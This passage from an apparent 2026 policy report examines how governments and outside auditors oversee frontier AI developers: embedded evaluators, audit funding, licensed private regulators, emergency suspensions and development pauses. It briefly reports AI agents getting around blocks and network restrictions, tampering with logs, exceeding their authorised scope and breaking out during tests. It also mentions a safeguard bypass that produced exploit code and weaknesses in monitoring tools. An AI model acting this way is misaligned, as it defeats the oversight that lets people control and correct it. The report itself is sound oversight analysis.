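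OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

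Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also exclude much of the kind of evidence that made METR's assessment of Anthropic informative, since METR drew heavily on interviews there. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

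An evaluator with one narrow, clear question can answer it sooner, and other experts can check the method more easily. But nobody looks at what lies outside the question, such as the events of May in the Hugging Face investigation, and the company usually has a say in what the question covers.

Even with good access, outside reviews come out late. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. But the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had already built the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR published its reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Embedded evaluators can warn the company much sooner, but a regulator that relies on the published reviews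 will always be reading about older models.

### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Their objection is a good one, because Accenture could lose far more from a damaged partnership than it earns from the evaluation. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, which would avoid this conflict but make oversight depend on donors.

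The table compares these arrangements with some existing laws and proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Models and their safeguards |
| Nonprofits at Anthropic, such as METR | Anthropic | The nonprofit, under Anthropic's plan | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
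| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Whether the framework is adequate |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | The government | The government | Cyber and weapons capabilities |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Mondaq's *AI*, 2026), but the audits judge each developer partly by standards it wrote itself. ARI (2026) therefore wants the federal government to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, and independent examiners to check companies against those standards. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by one of the people who developed independent verification, compares that approach to crash-testing a product, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable.

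California will soon start to designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). State senator Jerry McNerney proposed such organisations in SB 813 in 2025. An early version of the bill made certification voluntary and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection gives companies a reason to take part, but a lenient certificate could let through an unsafe system and then make it harder for the victims of an accident to sue successfully. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

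Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Maloy says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't specify who would choose or pay the examiners, and the sponsors are still asking for comments. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, even though that condition rules out a bonus for a good report.

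The White House accord of 29 September is weaker than any of these bills. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it commits their companies to internal and external auditors but is voluntary. OpenAI presents its four evaluation agreements as fulfilling the accord. If each company can decide what counts as fulfilment, the accord is mainly a public promise that journalists and politicians can hold against the signatories.

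Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent body in the summer of 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and is funded by the securities industry. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. An industry body could pay competitive salaries and write rules without waiting for Congress. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Even with that supervision, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version with no statute and no agency above it would depend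 on its members accepting its decisions.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a division of work that would use private examiners without leaving the companies in charge.

1. The government decides what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident.
2. Private organisations develop methods of achieving it and apply for a licence to regulate.
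3. Each AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results of the private regulators, and can fine them or take away their licences.

The government then needs to know only whether the licensed private regulators are testing the latest models well, not how to do the testing itself. These regulators can hire specialists at market salaries, and competition gives them a reason to find faster and cheaper methods. When a test stops being useful, they can replace it without an act of Congress.

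The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It would require a Commerce Department official to license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and the very largest developers would have to retain one. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers it the most promising proposal so far because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into a statute.

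The regulators might compete on leniency instead of quality. Suppose a strict regulator charges $5 million and usually delays a release by eight weeks, while a lenient one charges $20 million and usually delays it by two. If each week of delay costs the developer $50 million, the total cost is $405 million with the strict regulator and $120 million with the lenient one, so the developer saves $285 million by choosing the lenient one despite its higher fee. With only about five very large developers as customers, a regulator could hardly afford to lose one by being strict.

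The government can counter this by revoking licences, but only if it notices the leniency. If being lenient earns a regulator an extra $15 million a year, and its licence is worth $60 million in future profits, leniency is profitable unless the regulator expects at least a 25 percent chance each year of losing the licence. That is a high rate of detection when the harm is a rare disaster, because a regulator could approve unsafe models for years before one happened. The government would have to re-examine some of the regulator's decisions, which again requires experts of its own.

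The system would be safer if the government assigned the examiners and paid them from a levy on all developers, because a developer could not then reward a lenient examiner with its business. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, although examiners could still compete for assignments by finding problems that others had missed. At the industry's present size, a government-run assessment might be simpler still. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that it could be faster and more independent than a private assessment sector built from scratch.

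### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when an agency delegates safety checks to people the manufacturer pays. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

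Late in development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not know about the change and worked from a description of the weaker version. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report in 2020 criticised the agency for delegating too much to Boeing. It cited a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who did the delegated work perceived potential "undue pressure".

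The case is an imperfect test of regulatory markets, because the examiners worked for Boeing and did not compete for its business. Flying had also become much safer during decades when delegation was common. Government examiners can give in to pressure too. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

Two of the failures could easily recur with AI. An approval loses much of its value when the product changes afterwards, and AI companies change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Examiners also need to be able to report directly to the government. Boeing employees who reported a problem risked conflict with their employer, and AI auditors who report one risk losing a client. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

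### Can AI speed up the audits?

Auditors already need to examine more material than people can read. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had reached the open internet during tests. A person who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. OpenAI already uses its models to search its own records, and outside auditors will need similar tools. Government agencies may soon use some of them. In November, Senate appropriators proposed at least $5 million for AI-enabled security tests and automated assessments at civilian agencies, MeriTalk reports.

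Auditors can most easily start using AI for routine compliance checks. A model can compare a company's safety framework with the subjects the law requires it to cover, find what changed between two versions, or match incident reports against internal records. It can cite the passage behind each finding, so a person can check it in minutes.

Searching for misbehaviour is harder because most of the material is harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts contain a serious incident, and the tool finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless transcripts. It will flag 900 real incidents and about 481,000 false alarms. One person would need about four years to sort them at a minute each. That is a thousandth of the work of checking every transcript, but still too slow for a 30-day review. A second, more careful model could shorten the list, although every extra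 filter may discard some real incidents.

Missed incidents are the greater danger because nobody sees them. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts hardly helps. If an auditor reads 3,000 and finds nothing, they can conclude from the calculation above only that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an incident, so up to 481,000 could still contain one. Planting known cases among the records and counting how many the tool finds works better, provided the planted cases resemble real ones and the tool's makers don't know what they look like. People also have to attack the tool deliberately. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring with two people in three weeks, which is a small effort compared with the risk of relying on a monitor that doesn't work.

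The auditor's model should come from a different developer than the model it examines, to avoid shared blind spots. The transcripts could also contain instructions meant to mislead the auditor's model. The records have to be complete too, because even a perfect search can miss misconduct if the logs have been altered. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. A regulator should therefore require companies to store logs where their agents can't change them. It should also repeat the planted tests whenever either model changes.

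Automation does not speed up some of the slowest steps in an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI spent weeks negotiating with evaluators over access and publication, and METR had to wait for Anthropic's redactions before it could publish its report. If an auditor waits a month for permission to see records, a tool that searches them in a day instead of a week saves little time. A law that set access and publication rights in advance would save more.

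## Can laws adjust, and governments act, faster?

Legislatures can't pass a new statute every time AI changes, but they can reduce the need for new statutes by letting officials revise rules on a schedule or when a specified event occurs. This approach, called adaptive regulation, helps with changes that unfold over months. If a model turns out to be dangerous after its release, a government may have only days to act. The United States acted that quickly in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

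### Rules that can change without a new statute

A legislature can set a broad duty and leave the details to standards. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their staff as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the safety regulator approves and updates codes of practice for particular hazards. The duty is broad enough to cover machines that nobody had built in 1974. But until the standards exist, companies don't know exactly what they have to do, which is why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

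*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar duty for AI developers in September 2026. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Without standards, courts would have to decide what that duty requires.

Numerical thresholds are clearer, and a statute can let an agency revise them. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Parliament or the national governments can block the change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend to six. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, it falls by 42 percent in six months. A new threshold could therefore be out of date by the time it took effect.

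An agency may also leave such a power unused. In 1972 the US Treasury made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. It could have raised the threshold as prices rose, but half a century later it still hadn't, and $10,000 bought about a seventh of what it had in 1972.

A law can also require action when a measurement reaches a set level. Under a US banking law of 1991, regulators have to restrict a bank when its capital falls below certain ratios, and they normally have to take it over within 90 days if its capital falls into the lowest category. This gives them less room to delay in the hope that a failing bank will recover. But many banks reported adequate capital shortly before they failed in the financial crisis, because losses take time to appear in the accounts.

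Tests of AI can lag behind in the same way, and companies may not know which tests count. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 ties the government's voluntary review of models to benchmarks that, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out, the government had yet to develop and might never publish. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to underperform on the tests. But a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will qualify for review unless officials tell it more in private.

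An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law. Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the US Department of Energy's laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks over seven years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Seven years is a long time at the pace of AI progress METR estimates, but the department would also report to Congress every year.

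Legislators can still renew a law without much thought or let a useful one lapse. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, until three lapsed in March 2020 because politicians couldn't agree on new terms.

Deadlines for agencies work better when missing them has consequences. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of hazardous wastes, in stages. If a waste had no standard by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer dispose of it on land. Milder restrictions took effect automatically after two of the earlier deadlines. The waste industry, which would normally have gained from delay, now needed the agency to finish. The agency issued its last major set of standards on the final day. A federal appeals court overturned parts of that set in 1992,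 so the threat of a ban did not guarantee sound rules.

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, who writes a newsletter on AI accountability, recommends automatic default rules for AI too. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill on model reviews has the opposite default, because the developer can release its model if a review misses its deadline.

### Approving updates in advance

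In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. This rule works better for hip implants than for software that is regularly retrained on new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorised "predetermined change control plans", which let the FDA approve a range of later updates in advance.

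The company submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

Suppose an AI program looks for skin cancer in photographs from one type of camera. A plan might let its maker retrain it for other cameras if the new version still finds 95 percent of the melanomas in test photographs and wrongly flags no more than 10 percent of the harmless spots. The plan wouldn't let the maker add treatment advice, because that would change the purpose the FDA authorised the program for.

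This approach works because the FDA can specify what the program is for and measure how well it performs. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer often discovers what it can do only after training. No plan could list everything the model would learn from a much larger training run.

A plan could, however, cover limited changes, such as a new safety filter, to a model that regulators had already assessed. It would need to set limits on several measures, because an update can improve one and worsen another. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an improved filter that blocks a particular misuse of the model in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

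A plan for AI agents that do research could list permissions. A company might be free to make its agents faster but need a new review before it let them start large training runs without approval. The company would also have to compare each version with the last one that regulators assessed.

Someone has to be funded to judge these plans. According to Kornbluh, the FDA spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs. That is about 200 times the budget of the federal AI testing centre.

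### The proposals of late 2026

Under Senator Mark Kelly's framework, safeguards would depend on how hazardous an AI system is measured to be. According to Kornbluh, technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels and the safeguards that each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. US health authorities already classify laboratories in a similar way. Work with the Ebola virus, for instance, requires the highest of four biosafety levels, with sealed cabinets or full-body protective suits.

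A virologist knows which virus is in the freezer, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do, as Anthropic's ambiguous tests for biological risk showed. Companies would have a reason to pay for better tests if the agencies put such models in the higher level, and a reason to avoid better tests if the agencies chose the lower one.

Six months is also short, given that the EU's standards bodies missed a much longer deadline. Kelly's agencies could save time by starting from the companies' own safety frameworks, which already contain similar levels. Congress could add a default rule like the one for hazardous waste. For example, until the agencies published their standards, every leading company could be required to follow the strictest safeguards found in any of their frameworks.

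On 18 November, California Governor Newsom's experts recommended safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, the legal news service Law360 reports (Varona, 2026). State-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers, and the state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

Continuous oversight suits internal models better than a yearly audit because an auditor could see changes as they happen, without waiting for someone to decide whether they are "substantial". It could also supply the evidence for an emergency order. But legislators still have to turn the recommendations into law, and Congress could override that law.

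Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the largest developers to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Newsom's experts would make companies prove that the switch works. Switching off a model is fairly simple when customers use it over the internet. It is harder when the model runs inside the company as thousands of agents. These may get around a block, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

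A realistic test would therefore require a company to stop every running copy, including those on cloud providers' servers, and to cancel the passwords and keys that its agents hold. No switch can stop a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. Lawmakers also have to decide who may order a company to use the switch, and on what evidence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government faced those questions in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days after their release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

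| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm and withdraws both models worldwide within hours. |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sues the government over its loss of access. |
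| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5. |

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The government had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the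 models off for everyone.

The government had held these powers for years. In 2024, Bullock's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* listed the export regulations among the most promising existing tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

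Both grounds were doubtful for an order this broad. The department applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreigner. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't one. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

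Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's parameters or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic releases the technology to them. The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But copying them this way takes a very large number of answers, so it is a weak reason to cut off every foreign user. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left a court little time to rule.

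Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, claimed that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the method narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

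Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim. Anthropic also says researchers at the federal testing centre agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence suggests that the government overreacted, although officials may have had information they couldn't share.

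Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their approval for an "is informed" letter, and it held no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that the dispute ended in private talks between Anthropic executives and officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic trained the improved filter to block Amazon's method and agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to the German broadcaster DW.

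In 18 days, the government obtained a repair and a promise of earlier access to future models, far faster than any legislature could have acted. But an export order was poorly suited to this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using the method that alarmed the government, and American staff could have kept using both models to build their successors. The company's foreign engineers, however, might have been unable to help repair the model.

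The episode also put more pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

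### Regulation by presidential power

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) documents how US presidents increasingly regulate the economy themselves. They rely on the Constitution or on broad powers that Congress has given them, often for emergencies and national security. Courts review such decisions less closely than agency rules, and the president can skip most of the procedures that slow an agency down. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the result is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. A president can also decide which interest groups and experts to consult, according to a passage from the article quoted in a review in Jotwell, an online law journal.

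Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June suspension. The criticism doesn't fit perfectly, because an agency sent the letter and cited an act of Congress. But that act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures and the usual form of judicial review, so the practical effect was much the same.

The criticism fits the events of June. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. A secret letter without detailed reasons makes it hard to dispel the suspicion that politics influenced the decision, though none of this proves that it did.

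The process drew criticism from different political camps. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained to Kessler that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) argued that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework.

The department could make its decisions more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that make a model a concern and publish them under its existing category for emerging technologies. Every developer would then know what could trigger a restriction. But the list would take time to write and could miss unforeseen dangers.

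### Who can stop a model?

The table compares the June order with one existing law and two proposals.

| Power | What the government must show | Who decides | When the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | A risk to national security from exports | Commerce Department | Afterwards, in talks or in court |
| EU AI Act | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Normally before the decision |
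| Senate draft, September 2026 | That the model is unsafe | The government | Afterwards, in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A near-term risk of very serious harm | A federal judge | During the court case |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before deciding. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. It has to state its reasons, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This process combines speed with accountability better than the American letter did. But the Commission may hesitate to use the power against a US company, and an order to take a model off the market does little about a model that its developer uses only internally.

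Anthropic told the government in June that it should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, but then proposed a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft. The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours.

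In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without first hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The required level of harm is a greater obstacle than delay. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt any case would ever meet it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would almost certainly have fallen short, which may have been Anthropic's intention. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. The agents did little damage, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that a much worse attack was likely soon, while OpenAI held most of the evidence. A court would also need to know how likely the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $2 billion, but a judge might not call such an unlikely event "foreseeable".

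The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That would protect developers from an official with a grudge at another agency, but nobody else in the federal government could act if the Commerce Department were slow or unwilling.

### What a government needs to know first

The longer a suspension lasts, the more evidence a government should need for it. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, and a dangerous model would cause $2 billion in damage if it kept running. If the developer can repair the model in three days, the suspension costs $60 million and is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 3 percent (60/2,000). If the repair takes 18 days, the cost is $360 million, and the chance has to exceed 18 percent.

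The amounts are invented, but they suggest a way to divide the power to suspend a model between an agency and a judge. The agency could suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence if it gave its reasons. The suspension would expire unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. Developers would still suffer some unjustified suspensions, but these would be short, and officials would know they soon had to defend their decision.

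Even for a short order, officials need to know what the model can do that existing tools can't, which was the main point of dispute in June. They could have tested this by trying Amazon's method on several older models. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started to draft a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic describes it, the scale measures how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would help governments decide when to act, but the companies would be rating weaknesses in their own products, so officials would need to check the scores.

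Officials also need to know who depends on the model and whether the company can block only the dangerous use. The June order cut off organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure, and the government took two weeks to let some of them use it again. A suspension can therefore make cyberattacks easier. Anthropic's improved filter suggests that a targeted fix is sometimes enough, though the filter took time to build.

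A government can't collect all the information it needs in an afternoon. It must already have earlier test results, an up-to-date record of where each model runs, and contacts at the company who can answer at any hour. For internal models, it also needs to know which agents can start training runs or reach outside networks. In the Hugging Face case, an emergency power would have helped little unless OpenAI had also been required to report the alert it received two weeks before the break-in.

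## Can AI development be slowed until the rules catch up?

An emergency order can stop one dangerous model, but it doesn't give regulators more time to prepare for the next one. Development would have to slow down to give them that time. Proposals to slow it differ in who would act and what they would limit.

| Who acts | What slows down | Example from 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training, internal use or releases | Anthropic's delay of its next model | Rivals carry on |
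| Several companies | Whatever they agree to limit | A proposed agreement between US developers | It may break antitrust law |
| One country | All developers under its laws | A proposed US ban on superintelligence | Foreign developers carry on |
| Several countries | All developers in those countries | A proposed speed limit agreed with China | Each side must verify that the other complies |

### The call to pace the frontier

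In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading US AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask companies to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favour a similar approach. They want the government to prepare in ways that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, because slower progress could delay new medicines.

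Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

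Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about agents that deceive or attack. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he expects an extra year or two of safety research to greatly reduce the risk. His argument is more persuasive than a general appeal for caution because he explains what companies would do with the time.

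Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Anthropic was speeding up. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, the month after Amodei's essay. Around the same time, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. There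 is no sign that Amodei's essay had slowed his own company by October, but the acceleration doesn't prove that he was insincere, since most of his plan depends on other companies and governments.

### What the companies stopped

Several companies did stop some of their work in 2026.

| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | What the pause did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Other kinds of training |
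| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Other training environments |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, until it has better safeguards | Less capable models, and work without tools |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Models already on sale |
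| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model, from November to January | Small-scale research and safety work |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, so its pause did not keep a new model from customers for long.

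The September pause was broader because it also covered evaluations, during which most of the known break-ins had happened. Press Trust of India attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns.

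Anthropic's delay in November applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if the safeguards aren't ready in January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It has paused the general release of new advanced models too, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

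Moving staff probably matters more than the six weeks. If Anthropic improved its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, its average pace for the year would still be about 1.7 times the old one. It would have to stop for almost 25 weeks to get back to the old pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Regulators therefore can't plan around them.

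### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic is also testing a limit on AI research automation. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research sooner, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for writing such a "speed limit" into law. According to Diario TI, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

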